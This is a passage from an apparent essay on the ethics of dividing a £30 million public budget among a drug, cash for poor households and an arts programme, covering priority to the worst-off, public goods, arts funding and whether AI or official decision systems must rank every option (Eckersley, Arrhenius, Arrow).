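There are two simple ways to turn this into a formula. An authority could maximise the number of people who reach a threshold s, or it could minimise the total shortfall below it,

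S = Σ max(0, s − wᵢ).

With a threshold of 50, the poor are below it and the patients above it, so programme B reduces the shortfall by 700 units and A doesn't reduce it. With a threshold of 75, everybody is below it, and A reduces the shortfall by 1,000. With a threshold of 40, nobody is below it, so the principle gives no guidance.

Counting how many people fall below a threshold is worse, because tiny differences in where the threshold is set can decide the result. The cash would lift 10,000 people over a threshold of 45.05 but nobody over one of 45.10. An official under pressure to meet such a target would do best to ignore the very poorest and help those just under the line.

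Defenders of sufficiency can reply that some thresholds aren't arbitrary. There is a real difference between having enough to eat and going hungry, and perhaps a similar one for housing, but it is harder to say how many years of life are enough.

### Small benefits to many people

All the formulas so far, apart from maximin and leximin, allow enough small gains to outweigh a large one. Programme C scores lower than the drug because it has only 300,000 users. If it had 600,000, its total would be about 1,030 units, and a utilitarian would let 500 people die two years earlier so that 600,000 others could each have 15 hours' worth of enjoyment.

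Taurek (1977) argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* against adding up different people's losses, even when the losses are equally large. He imagined owning a drug that could save either one person, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers who need a fifth each. Most people think he should save the five because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek then supposed that the drug belonged to David instead, and asked how anyone could persuade him to give it up. If someone told David that the five deaths would be worse, he might ask, "Worse for whom?" They would be worse for the five, but David's death would be worse for him, and no single person would suffer all five deaths.

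Taurek suggested tossing a coin to decide which of two groups to rescue, so that everyone has an equal chance. Philosophers usually credit him with the principle that each person must have the greatest equal chance of rescue, but Lang and Lawlor argue in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* (2016) that he defended something weaker. A middle position, in Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, grants that the coin toss has some moral value, which might justify it when the two groups are nearly equal in size.

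Taurek's case is weaker for a public authority than for a private owner. David may keep his own drug, but taxpayers have all contributed to the authority's budget, and most don't know which illness they will have. If six people each had the same chance of being the one who needs the whole dose, a rule of saving the five would give everyone a five in six chance of survival, compared with one in two from a coin toss. All six would have reason to choose the rule in advance. This argument is harder to apply to the £30 million case, because the patients and the poor already know which group they are in.

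Other philosophers think the number of people affected matters, but only among harms of similar seriousness. In an example from Thomas Scanlon, which Bertram quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), Jones is trapped in a television station and receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has up to an hour to run. Scanlon thought they should free him at once, however many people were watching. Bertram doubted that ordinary moral opinion supported Scanlon. Frances Kamm argued similarly that a rescuer who can save only one of two people shouldn't choose between them based on which rescue would also allow the rescuer to cure a third person's sore throat.

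Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his version "Aggregate Relevant Claims". The decision maker first discards claims that are too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side, then adds up the rest. He intends it to explain why many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm.

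Suppose the authority discards any claim less than a tenth as strong as the strongest competing one. A concert-goer's 15 hours are less than a thousandth of a patient's two years, so programme C is ruled out however large its audience. The household's 25 days are about a twenty-ninth of the patient's two years, so the cash is ruled out too. Priority to the worst-off could strengthen the households' claims, but they would reach a tenth only once γ reached about 2.4. At a γ of 1 or 2, the authority would choose the drug if it discarded weak claims and the cash if it didn't.

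An exact cut-off is hard to justify, and it can produce odd reversals. Suppose 100 people have claims of strength 1 and one person on the other side has a claim of 5. All the claims are relevant, so the 100 win by 100 to 5. Now add one person with a claim of 20 to each side. The claims of strength 1 are too weak to count against a claim of 20, so the side with the 100 people now loses by 20 to 25. Patrick Tomlin argues in *On Limited Aggregation* that the view breaks plausible requirements of consistency, and Mann defends it against his criticism in *The relevance view*.

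Limits on adding up small benefits make most sense for single emergencies like Jones's, but authorities make these choices every year. Someone who benefited from the arts programme annually for 50 years would gain about a month of good life in total. If an authority dismissed her claim as trivial each year, it would deny her more over that time than the cash gives a poor household. Officials setting an annual budget would do better to compare what whole policies do for people over many years, and few benefits look so small when measured that way.

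### Who counts as worst off

Suppose the patients in programme A are 30 rather than about 75, and that without the drug they will die with a lifetime well-being of 28. They still gain two units each. Programme A now has the larger total and goes to people who are worse off than the poor households, so it ranks higher at every value of γ. Raising the degree of priority now favours the drug instead of the cash.

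The result depends on judging people by their lives as a whole. The households on £12,000 are poorer than the patients on £30,000 in both versions of the case, so an AI system that identified the worst-off from tax records would favour the households in both. It might also count a medical student with a low income as badly off and miss a retired man with a comfortable pension who had spent 40 years in pain. Tax records don't measure lifetime well-being, so an authority that cares about it would have to estimate it from age, health, past earnings and whatever else it was allowed to use.

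Parfit distinguished three groups who might deserve priority: people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off now, and people with the most urgent needs. He imagined a choice between treating a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich and paying for seaside holidays for an equal number of poor people. The treatment would bring only a little relief, so everyone involved would prefer the holiday. Funding the treatment would therefore give a smaller benefit to people who are better off. Parfit didn't find it absurd to favor the treatment anyway, but he thought this view had nothing to do with equality and set it aside.

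Hospitals can't easily set aside how badly off patients are now. If doctors ranked patients by their whole lives, a rich woman with a broken leg might wait behind a poor man with a cold. Whole-life comparisons seem better suited to setting budgets and rules, where officials are deciding who will have what kind of life, than to emergency departments.

Adler's simulations indicate how much the choice of method matters for larger policies. He divided Americans into groups by age and income, and calculated how much a small reduction in this year's risk of death should count for each group. The figures below compare four of the groups with γ set at 2, which he considers a moderate degree of priority. The last column uses the value of a statistical life, based on what members of each group would pay for that reduction.

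| Group | Adding up well-being | Priority, γ = 2 | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, low income | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Aged 60, top income | 2.3 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| Aged 20, low income | 2.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Aged 20, top income | 5.7 | 5.4 | 44.6 |

Adding up well-being favours the rich here because the model assumes that a year on a high income contains more well-being. Giving priority to the worst-off reverses this, though it might not with a smaller γ. Adler also calculated the most a programme could cost each person and still be worthwhile, if it reduced risk by an average of 1 in 100,000, mainly helped the poorest and charged everyone the same. The maximum was $15 by willingness to pay, $32 by adding up well-being and $98 with priority to the worst-off.

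### Fair innings

The table also shows that younger people get priority. If the authority only adds up well-being, saving a 20-year-old on a low income counts for 2.8 times as much as saving a 60-year-old, because the younger person has more years to gain. If the authority also gives priority to the worse-off, the figure rises to 9.1, because the younger person has had fewer years of life so far.

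Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, discussed a similar idea called "fair innings", the feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, perhaps 70 years. On this view, people who die sooner have been cheated, and people who live longer have had more than their entitlement. Adler cites a test case from the philosopher Greg Bognar, in which a doctor has enough of a drug to treat only one of two patients, aged 20 and 70. The drug would give either patient ten more years in good health, so the QALY gain is identical. Someone who accepts the fair innings argument would save the 20-year-old, who would reach only 30, while the other patient has already reached 70.

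Critics call this ageist because it puts people at a disadvantage for a characteristic they can't change, much as racial discrimination does. The standard reply is that age differs from race because everybody who lives long enough passes through every age. A rule that favours the young gives each person an advantage early in life and a disadvantage later, so it can treat people equally over whole lives. People who are already old when the rule begins may feel they have lost something they were promised, but they have had the 70 years the rule is meant to secure, and their complaint is more about broken expectations than a short life.

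Another objection, from the philosopher John Harris, is that an old person who wants to go on living stands to lose the rest of her life, just as a young person does, and nobody else can say that her life matters less. This is a good reason not to call old people's lives less valuable, but it doesn't show that past years are irrelevant. If two people equally want another ten years, and one has already lived 50 years longer than the other, that difference seems a better basis for choosing between them than a coin toss.

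A fixed cut-off at 70 is much harder to defend. It would give a year of life at 69 full weight and a year at 71 none, and since women live longer than men on average, it would shift treatment towards men. It also ignores how good people's lives have been. A woman of 75 who had been ill since childhood might have a lifetime well-being of 40, lower than that of the poor households in the case. The Atkinson formula would give her priority over them, but a cut-off would give her nothing. An authority that wants to act on the fair innings idea should reduce the weight gradually and consider more than age.

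### Longer lives while others die young or poor

The fair innings argument appears to count against spending public money on extending lives that are already long. People who die at 50 after a life in poverty have had fewer years than the typical beneficiary of a drug for the very old, and usually worse ones. If the authority has to choose between them, the case for helping the poor first is strong, provided the benefits are similar in size.

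Suppose programme A were a treatment that slowed ageing and raised the lifetime well-being of 500 people from 80 to 100. It would add 10,000 units, compared with 700 for the cash. The Atkinson formula would favour the cash only if γ were above about 3.9. An official with that much concern for the worst-off would approve a transfer from a person at 70 to a person at 45 even if 82% of it were lost. Some people would accept that, but their view would be close to leximin. Opponents of life extension who don't hold such an extreme view would have to argue that the treatment is expensive or that its benefits are small.

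Whether to permit life extension is a separate question from whether to pay for it. Critics sometimes object to life extension because only the rich would have it, but banning a treatment that people buy with their own money would be levelling down again. A ban would narrow the gap in lifespans without adding a day to a poor person's life, unless the money then went to the poor. The objection to public funding is much stronger, because in the £30 million case the money would go to poor households. That objection rests on opportunity cost, so it doesn't depend on unequal lifespans being bad in themselves.

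But opportunity cost applies to much more than drugs for the old. An authority that refused to lengthen lives while others were poor would have to ask the same question about hip replacements and university courses, and would have to consider people in other countries too. Parfit observed that the Priority View naturally has universal scope, since a person's low level of well-being matters whether or not she belongs to the same community. If £30 million spent abroad could give 5,000 children another 40 years of life each (an invented figure), it would do far more good than any of the three programmes, and for people who were far worse off.

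People who believe in equality for reasons of justice can more easily limit their concern to their own country, because they may think fairness applies only among members of a community who share its institutions. Someone who holds the Priority View needs a separate reason to do this, and the authority's role might supply one. Taurek thought a private person could give his own drug to a friend. He also accepted that an army doctor with the last of the army's supply would have to give it to five soldiers, even if he would rather save a friend from another country. A ministry that holds taxpayers' money for its residents' benefit is in a similar position. Its duty to them could justify spending the £30 million at home, but it owes that duty to both the patients and the poor households.

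## Public money for the arts and other public goods while some people are poor

The comparisons so far have assumed that all three programmes must draw on the same £30 million. Programme C, the arts programme, has seldom come first in them, and paying for concerts may seem odd while some households live on £12,000 a year. Since the programme is worth more to its users than it costs, perhaps they could pay for it themselves and leave the public money for other people. That depends largely on whether the programme is a public good.

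### Why markets supply too little

A public good, such as street lighting, is one that a person can use without using it up, and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. Economists call a concert in a hall a club good, because one listener's enjoyment takes nothing from another's but staff can turn away people without tickets. The same concert in a park might be a public good, depending on the loudspeakers and on whether the public would accept a fence, as Patten points out in *Public Good Fairness*.

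The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates the free-rider problem with two neighbours, Bob and Sally, who would each value a radio station at 100. The station costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob is better off not paying, and the same is true for her. So they get no station, although both would have preferred to split the cost of one.

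Real people are more generous than Bob and Sally. In a common experiment, players choose how much of their money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. They typically contribute between 40% and 60% of what would be best for the group, but they give less as the game goes on. Voluntary giving can therefore provide some public goods, though usually not enough.

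### Samuelson's condition

The American economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good would be enough. With bread, each loaf has to be worth its cost to the one person who eats it. Everybody uses the same street light, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. A government should keep adding units as long as

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ c,

where v₁ is the most that the first person would pay for one further unit, and c is what that unit costs. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, treats this as the basic rule of benefit-cost analysis, but only if the taxes that pay for the good don't distort people's choices, for example by discouraging work. If raising £30 million did another £3 million of damage, programme C would have to be worth £33 million.

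The authority can't buy half of programme C, so it has to compare the total value with the total cost. At £120 per user, C is worth £36 million, which is more than its £30 million cost even with the £3 million added. The programme is therefore worth having, but another use of the money might be better.

### Charging the users

If each user paid £100, the charge would raise the full £30 million and each would still be £20 better off. The authority could then give its own £30 million to the poor households, so the concerts would not reduce what they receive. User charges can't fund the other two programmes, because charging households for a cash payment would cancel it, and the drug costs £60,000 per patient, twice the median income. An AI system that had to pick one of the three programmes for a single sum would never propose charging the concert-goers and giving the public money to the poor,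 which would benefit both groups.

The £30 million from ticket sales is not also available for the poor, because people pay the £100 to get the concerts. Without the concerts, the £100 would be an ordinary tax, and there would be no reason to impose it on music lovers instead of everyone with the same income.

The calculation also relies on all users valuing the programme equally. Suppose half valued it at £200 and half at £40. The total would still be £36 million, but the second group would not pay a £100 charge, so it would raise only £15 million. A £200 charge would cover the cost, but it would leave no gain for those who paid and exclude 150,000 people whom the authority could have admitted at no extra cost. Charging the first group £180 and the second £20 would cover the cost and leave every user with a gain, if officials could tell who belonged to which group.

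Governments usually can't find out how much people value a public good by asking them, because people who expect to pay according to their answers have a reason to understate the value. Economists have designed schemes in which nobody gains by lying, but the payments they require can be enormous. In the Groves–Clarke mechanism, people state their net benefit, and each person then receives a payment equal to the sum of the others' answers. With 300,000 users who each stand to gain £20, every user would receive nearly £6 million, for a total of £1.8 trillion.

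It is also hard to charge for a good that anyone can enjoy. Sometimes the provider can attach the charge to something else, as when shipowners paid for British lighthouses through dues collected in port. The trade-off also returns if the treasury puts money from concert tickets into its general fund, because the government then has to choose between spending it on concerts and spending it on hospitals or benefits.

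Even when a charge would work, the authority may have reasons not to impose one. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that parks and schools should be open to everyone because citizens meet there as equals, which they can't do if owners exclude people who don't pay. This is a good argument for free parks, but a weaker one for a free concert series, where the authority could sell most of the tickets and give spare seats to people who can't afford a ticket.

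### Rawls's exchange branch

John Rawls proposed that compulsory taxes pay for whatever justice requires, including transfers to poorer people. A separate "exchange branch" of government, with its own representatives, would handle further public goods that some citizens want. It could spend money only if taxpayers agreed on how to share the cost, "if not unanimously, then approximately so".

Rawls took this condition from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. It is less strict than it sounds, because people needn't all pay the same. In Patten's example, a good costs $100 and is worth $75, $35 and nothing to three people. If they pay $70, $30 and nothing, nobody has a reason to object, but if they split the bill equally, the third person loses about $33.

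Under this scheme, B and C would not compete for the same budget. If justice entitles the poor households to more money, they should get it before anyone votes on concerts. Rawls assumed that incomes were already fair when the exchange branch began its work. Where incomes aren't fair, people may owe others some of the money they offer for concerts.

Free riding is a serious difficulty for the exchange branch. A music lover who claims to dislike music saves £100, while the programme loses only one 300,000th of its funding. Rae goes further in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, arguing that this kind of government by consent is logically unattainable.

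Patten relaxes the condition. He thinks voluntary payment is itself unfair to people who enjoy things that need many participants, because free riders raise the price for everyone else. Compulsory taxation is therefore sometimes fairer, especially when free riding is common, few people are indifferent to the good, and the tax costs those people little.

Programme C would be a doubtful candidate for this treatment. Suppose the authority had a million taxpayers and couldn't sell tickets. A tax of £30 each would cover the programme's cost, but the 700,000 who never used it would pay £21 million of it. Exempting the 10,000 poor households would add only about 30p to everyone else's bill, so the authority could easily protect the poor but would find it harder to justify the tax to the other non-users.

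The political theorist David Miller would exempt some cultural goods, such as a community's language, architecture and natural beauty, from the unanimity rule because they help hold the community together. Patten replies that a country can survive changes in all of these. He also says that citizens who would stop supporting the welfare state if they lost their favourite buildings are like blackmailers. A government might give in to them, but it couldn't offer their threat as a justification to everyone else.

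### Dworkin on a rich culture

In "Can a Liberal State Support Art?", the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people who never visit a theatre still benefit from the arts. He compared a culture to a shared language, which gives its users more ways to think and live when it is rich. Nobody can be shut out of a culture, so it is much closer to a public good than a seat at the opera is. He also thought each generation had a duty to leave its culture at least as rich as it found it. According to "A Matter of Principle", a London Review of Books review of the book containing the essay, the state must not support one kind of art as more excellent than another.

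The philosopher Noël Carroll objected that many other activities also enrich a culture, as football and television surely do. Preferring a complex culture to a simple one may also take sides about how people should live, which Dworkin wanted the state to avoid. Murray, in *Liberalism, Art, and Funding*, concedes that the critics undermined Dworkin's main arguments, and tries to save only part of his case.

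Hume (2024) offers a more modest version in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*. He thinks the arts need only be one of several effective ways to help citizens understand each other. He imagines a woman in a close religious community who never visits galleries and finds a new gay bookshop baffling. Over the years she sees books in shop windows and photographs in public buildings, and both she and her neighbours become less puzzled. She benefits from arts funding without buying a ticket. Hume compares this with train subsidies, which benefit passengers but also give everyone cleaner air.

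This is plausible, but he offers no measurements to show that a pound spent on the arts does more for mutual understanding than a pound spent on schools. His argument also covers less art than Dworkin's. It would exclude Cubism, because he sees little connection between Paris a century ago and life in a modern democracy.

Even if the state may fund the arts, it doesn't follow that it should do so while people are poor. Hume sets that question aside, but Munoz-Darde's *In the Face of Austerity* (2013) takes up the worry that the money could better meet basic needs. Harry Brighouse, another critic of arts funding, thought that the residents of a poor city needed a redistribution of wealth, which they could spend as they liked. That seems right about concert tickets, which a household with an extra £3,000 can buy. It is less convincing about a park, because no household can buy one with £3,000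 and free riding might stop households from buying one together.

### Raz on valuable ways of life

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz argued that governments may promote valuable ways of life and need not stay neutral about how people should live. Philosophers call this position perfectionism. Raz reasoned that people can direct their own lives only if they have worthwhile options to choose from, and that some options disappear unless many people help to sustain them. On this view, a government can say openly that it supports an orchestra because the music is good.

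Jonathan Quong objects that such policies treat citizens as poor judges of their own lives, since people who valued opera enough would pay for it. A perfectionist can answer that nobody has to attend, and that refusing to pay isn't always a mistake. Bob and Sally, for example, both wanted the radio station. Quong accepts this for genuine public goods, but points out that opera houses and galleries can sell tickets. Raz's case is therefore stronger for landscapes and fine public buildings than for opera seats.

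Taxpayers who think publicly funded music is worthless still have a complaint. Rawls became more sympathetic to perfectionist arguments in ordinary politics, as long as basic rights and justice were not at stake. A vote may be the best answer to those taxpayers, since counting listeners can't settle whether the music is good.

### Research into ageing

Programme A's drug is not a public good, because two patients can't take the same dose and a clinic can refuse to supply it. But once scientists understand how to slow ageing, any number of people can use that knowledge without depleting it. A patent lets its holder restrict use of the discovery for a time, so it works like a delayed user charge and has the same drawback of excluding people who could have benefited at little extra cost.

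So markets will probably pay for too little basic research into ageing, and there is a case for public money. Whether it should come before poverty relief depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose £30 million of research had a 1 in 50 chance of giving a million people an extra month of healthy life. At £70,000 per QALY, that chance would be worth about £117 million, more than the £85 million that the cash payments were worth with η at 1.3. If the chance were 1 in 100, it would be worth £58 million and the cash would win. (These figures are invented, and they ignore the cost of making the treatment and the wait for it.)

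Most of the million people would also live outside the authority's area. An authority that counted only its own residents would have a reason to let other governments pay, just as Bob waits for Sally. A discovery open to all in principle may also reach the rich first. The poor households would get either £3,000 now or a small chance of a treatment they might not be able to afford.

### Value beyond the benefit to people

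Some people think art deserves support even if nobody benefits. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that intrinsic value gives even a selfish taxpayer with no taste for art a reason to pay. The Other Journal's *Art in Public* (2009) describes this argument and two objections from Richard Manning. Manning objected that Feinberg didn't show that the aesthetic value of art is itself intrinsically valuable, and that he didn't answer a taxpayer who believes people should pay only for what benefits them.

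A social welfare function leaves intrinsic value out altogether. If a fire destroyed a great painting in a sealed vault, and nobody would ever have seen it or learned of its loss, everyone's well-being would stay the same and so would the score. Anyone who regrets the fire has to add something to the formula:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + k × (artistic value),

where k says how much artistic value counts against well-being. The extra term should cover only what remains after counting every benefit to people. Users may already have included their admiration for the music in the £120, and some people would pay to keep a cathedral standing even if they never visited it.

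Surveys of private benefits cannot reveal k, but it might come from values that a community shares. The economist Richard Musgrave thought that people accept some values as members of a community, including a regard for learning and the arts, even when their personal preferences differ (described in Desmarais-Tremblay, 2021). On that view, it is up to the community to decide k together.

Without distributional weights, programme C's artistic value would have to be £34 million, on top of the benefit to users, to match the drug. With η at 1.3, it would have to be £49 million to match the cash payments. If the users can pay their £100 each, the authority can put on the concerts without deciding what k is.

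## Whether a system has to rank every option

Even if ticket sales pay for the concerts, somebody has to choose between the drug and the cash payments. That doesn't mean the authority, or a system working for it, must first judge one to be better.

### Choosing without judging best

In a complete ranking, one of any two options is better or they are equally good. A partial order leaves some pairs uncompared, but people with gaps in their rankings still act. Someone who can't say whether a year abroad would be better than a year at home will still do one or the other.

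A single choice therefore doesn't show that an official ranks one option above the other. An official who picks the drug over the cash may think it better, may think the two are equally good, or may have tossed a coin. More choices give an observer more evidence. If she also picks both the drug and the cash over the arts programme, an economist can write down a ranking that fits all three choices and a formula that reproduces them. But a clerk who always picked the programme whose letter came first in the alphabet would leave the same record.

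Choices can also mislead a system that learns from them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that developers of language models usually show people two answers and ask which is better. People who can't compare the two have no way to say so, and they may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The paper proves that such a person will look irrational to a system that assumes she has a complete ranking. It argues that systems should accept "I can't compare these" as an answer.

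### Doing nothing also allocates the money

When an authority waits because it can't decide, its inaction is in effect a fourth programme. In the £30 million case, it can't save the money, so it loses the money if it waits past the deadline. The patients would then go without the drug, the households would stay on £12,000, and whoever received the money next would benefit instead.

Comparing a programme with letting the money lapse is often easy, unlike choosing between the drug and the cash. If the money lapses, nobody in the authority's area gets the help that any of the three programmes would provide. Unless the next holder of the money would do more good with it, the authority can rank every programme above doing nothing, even if it can't rank the programmes against each other. A system that stopped whenever it couldn't rank two programmes would let the money lapse, even though the authority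 knew that this was worse than funding any of them.

### Eckersley's argument against complete rankings

Eckersley argues that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a complete ranking of options. He notes that public bodies already weigh benefits to some people against benefits to others, so an AI system could take over the tools they use. He adds that those tools, such as the QALY and the value of a statistical life, are objective functions that a system could maximise.

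Eckersley then turns to impossibility theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. According to these theorems, any complete ranking of such outcomes must break at least one principle that most people find compelling. He concludes that high-stakes systems should have uncertain objectives, so that in some cases they don't identify a best action.

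He means this to cover rigid bureaucracies as well as software. The blog sicpers.info gives Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, as an example of a decision support system that tried to optimise a whole society.

Eckersley rejects three easier responses. Developers could let a system learn its objective from people's choices, but the theorems still apply if the result is a complete ranking. They could set an exchange rate between total and average well-being, but a rate that seems sensible for today's population might let the total far outweigh the average if the population grew. Or they could decide which principle to give up, as some philosophers have. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build that decision into a system while there is so little political agreement about it.

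### A cycle with four conditions

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved the theorems that Eckersley relies on. The simplest uses four conditions, and Thomas proves it in three lines in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. The version below adds invented numbers for lifetime well-being, where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it, 1 to 3 are lives barely worth living, and 100 is an excellent life.

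| World | Who lives in it | Comparison | Condition behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people at 100 | At least as good as world 4 | Quality |
| 2 | The same 1,000 at 101, and 999,000 more people at 1 | At least as good as world 1 | Dominance addition |
| 3 | 1,000,000 people at 2 | At least as good as world 2 | Inequality aversion |
| 4 | 1,000,000 people at 3 | Better than world 3 | Egalitarian dominance |

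Dominance addition is the condition that improving every existing person's life and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.

In World 3, the 1,000 best-off people each lose 99 units and the other 999,000 each gain one, which makes everyone equal. Inequality aversion is the condition that such a change makes things no worse if enough people gain, and 999,000 are enough by assumption. The gains total 999,000 units and the losses 99,000.

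Everybody is slightly better off in world 4 than in world 3, so world 4 is better by egalitarian dominance. Hardly anyone would dispute that step. Together, the three steps imply that world 4 is better than world 1.

The quality condition contradicts this. It requires at least one population with excellent lives to be at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have lives barely worth living. If world 1 is such a population, it is at least as good as world 4. No consistent ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

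A utilitarian who adds up well-being will reject quality, because they rank world 4, with 3,000,000 units, above world 1, with only 100,000. Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who averages well-being will reject dominance addition, because the average falls from 100 to 1.1 between worlds 1 and 2. A rule that counted only the best-off person would conflict with inequality aversion. All three rules can rank the four worlds. The theorem shows that every such ranking violates at least one condition, which is a weaker result than showing that the worlds can't be ranked.

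### How much has to stay uncertain

Eckersley's first proposal is to leave some comparisons open. He proves that a system must leave at least two of the four open, for example inequality aversion and quality. Suppose it accepts the three steps from world 1 to world 4 and leaves open only whether world 1 is at least as good as world 4. The three steps already imply that world 4 is better, so that comparison isn't open.

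This avoids asserting the opposite of the two conditions but doesn't satisfy them. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction". Thomas's proof assumes a consistent ranking but not a complete one, so the four conditions still conflict when a ranking has gaps. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) presents a related theorem designed to allow for gaps. A partial order lets a system leave worlds 1 and 4 unranked against each other, but if it has to choose between them, people who hold the condition it neglects will have the same complaint as before.

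Eckersley's second proposal is to give the system probabilities instead of gaps. It might be 70% confident that one outcome is better than another. Let p₁ be the probability that the first condition is violated, and so on round the cycle. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four, so

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ ≥ 1,

and the largest of the four must be at least 1/4. In a cycle with n steps, some condition has a probability of violation of at least 1/n, which is 25% for four steps and about 17% for six.

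The 25% measures doubt about a condition, not how often a system will harm anyone. Uncertainty also doesn't reduce the sum of the probabilities. A system built by a convinced utilitarian would violate the quality condition with a probability of 100% and the others with a probability of zero, while a system with evenly spread uncertainty would violate each with a probability of 25%. Eckersley prefers the even spread because such a system wouldn't always sacrifice the same objective. That preference is reasonable when nobody knows which condition is wrong, but weak for someone with good reason to reject a particular one.

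If the doubt is spread at 25% each, the system is 75% confident that world 2 is at least as good as world 1, and equally confident about every other step, including the one from world 4 back to world 1. It could then go round in a circle if it compared only two worlds at a time, preferring each new world to the last. Comparing all four at once would leave it with no favourite, because each would have a 25% chance of being the best. So designers who use probabilities have to make the system compare all the options together before it acts.

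### Why complete rankings exist for the £30 million case

The cycle depends on adding 999,000 people between world 1 and world 2. But the same patients, households and concert-goers exist whichever of the three programmes the authority funds, so dominance addition never applies and the cycle can't arise.

If the population is fixed and officials can compare people's well-being, they can rank every option in several ways. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, describe the two extremes, utilitarianism and leximin. The Atkinson formula covers the range between them. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives a utilitarian kind of ranking for fixed populations from assumptions it presents as weak. So Eckersley's theorems don't show that the drug, the cash and the concerts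 can't be ranked.

The theorems are more relevant to choices that affect how many people will exist. Eckersley mentions fertility among the things a system allocating medical resources would have to trade off, and an authority choosing between a fertility clinic and a hospice would be making such a choice. Climate policy also affects population size.

Even there, the theorems may matter less than they seem to. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, observe that no real policy involves an unlimited number of people. They prove that complete rankings can satisfy several of the usual conditions when these are restricted to populations below some enormous size, such as 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the universe. They also point out that rival theories sometimes recommend the same policy. Educating young women in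 poor countries, for example, might raise both total and average well-being in the long run.

They qualify both replies. With limits that high, a utilitarian could still prefer a vast population with lives barely worth living to many billions of people with excellent lives, which may be just as hard to accept as the original conclusion. Someone might also prove new theorems for limited populations. Supporters of the rival theories may still disagree about a particular policy, as utilitarians and strong believers in priority do about the drug and the cash.

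That disagreement over weights remains in the £30 million case. The case also doesn't refute Eckersley's conjecture that similar theorems will appear for almost any set of competing goals, such as well-being, freedom, knowledge and fairness. He suspects that most existing theorems are about well-being only because economists have been putting it into formulas for over a century.

*The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) supports him, because it finds a clash that doesn't depend on adding people. Suppose officials refuse to let tiny gains to any number of well-off people justify a much larger loss to the worst-off. Suppose they also think their verdict shouldn't change if everyone in both outcomes were copied the same number of times. They then have to accept maximin, under which a tiny gain to the worst-off outweighs substantial losses to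 any number of better-off people. Many of them would find that just as objectionable.

An official can avoid the problem by accepting one of these results, and whichever she accepts, she can still rank every option. Eckersley's conclusion is therefore too strong for ordinary budgets. A system that divides money among living people can rank every option, but any ranking it uses will reflect a position that many reasonable people reject. That is a good reason to ask who chose the ranking, whether it is used by an AI system or by a civil servant with a spreadsheet.

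### Arrow's theorem

A system that has to combine several people's rankings faces a different difficulty. Suppose one member of a three-person committee ranks the drug first, then the cash, then the concerts. The second ranks the cash first, then the concerts, then the drug. The third ranks the concerts first, then the drug, then the cash. By two votes to one, the committee prefers the drug to the cash, the cash to the concerts and the concerts to the drug. The majority's preferences form a circle, although each member's ranking is consistent.

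The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent group ranking while meeting three further conditions. The group must prefer one option to another if everyone in it does, its ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two, and no single member may always get her way.

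Arrow's rule uses only rankings, so it can't take into account that the drug gives a patient two years while a concert gives a listener a pleasant evening. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on the economist Amartya Sen explains that older theory assumed each person could rank the options but assumed nothing about comparisons between people. If officials can compare gains, they can add them up or give extra weight to the worse-off, and both methods avoid Arrow's result. Eckersley accepts that, for this reason, the theorem may not apply to AI systems.

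The comparisons don't have to be exact. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, objected that economists had considered only full comparability and none at all. Suppose officials agree that a unit of well-being for a poor household counts for somewhere between 1 and 2 units for a patient. The cash produces a total gain of 700 units, so it is worth between 700 and 1,400. The drug is worth 1,000, which falls within that range, so they can't rank the two. If they narrow the range to between 1.5 and 2, the cash is worth at least 1,050 and comes first, although they still disagree about the exact figure.

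Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when officials can compare both levels and differences of well-being, the rules available to them must ignore a range of distributional issues. Arrhenius adds that anyone who avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem by comparing people's well-being will face Arrhenius's own impossibility theorem once the number of people can vary.

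Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to give up completeness. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a common method that keeps only the comparisons everyone agrees on, then considers the options that no other option beats. If all three committee members had ranked the concerts last, this method would have eliminated the concerts. With the rankings above, the members don't agree on any pair, so the method rules out none of the three programmes.

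### Options that resist comparison

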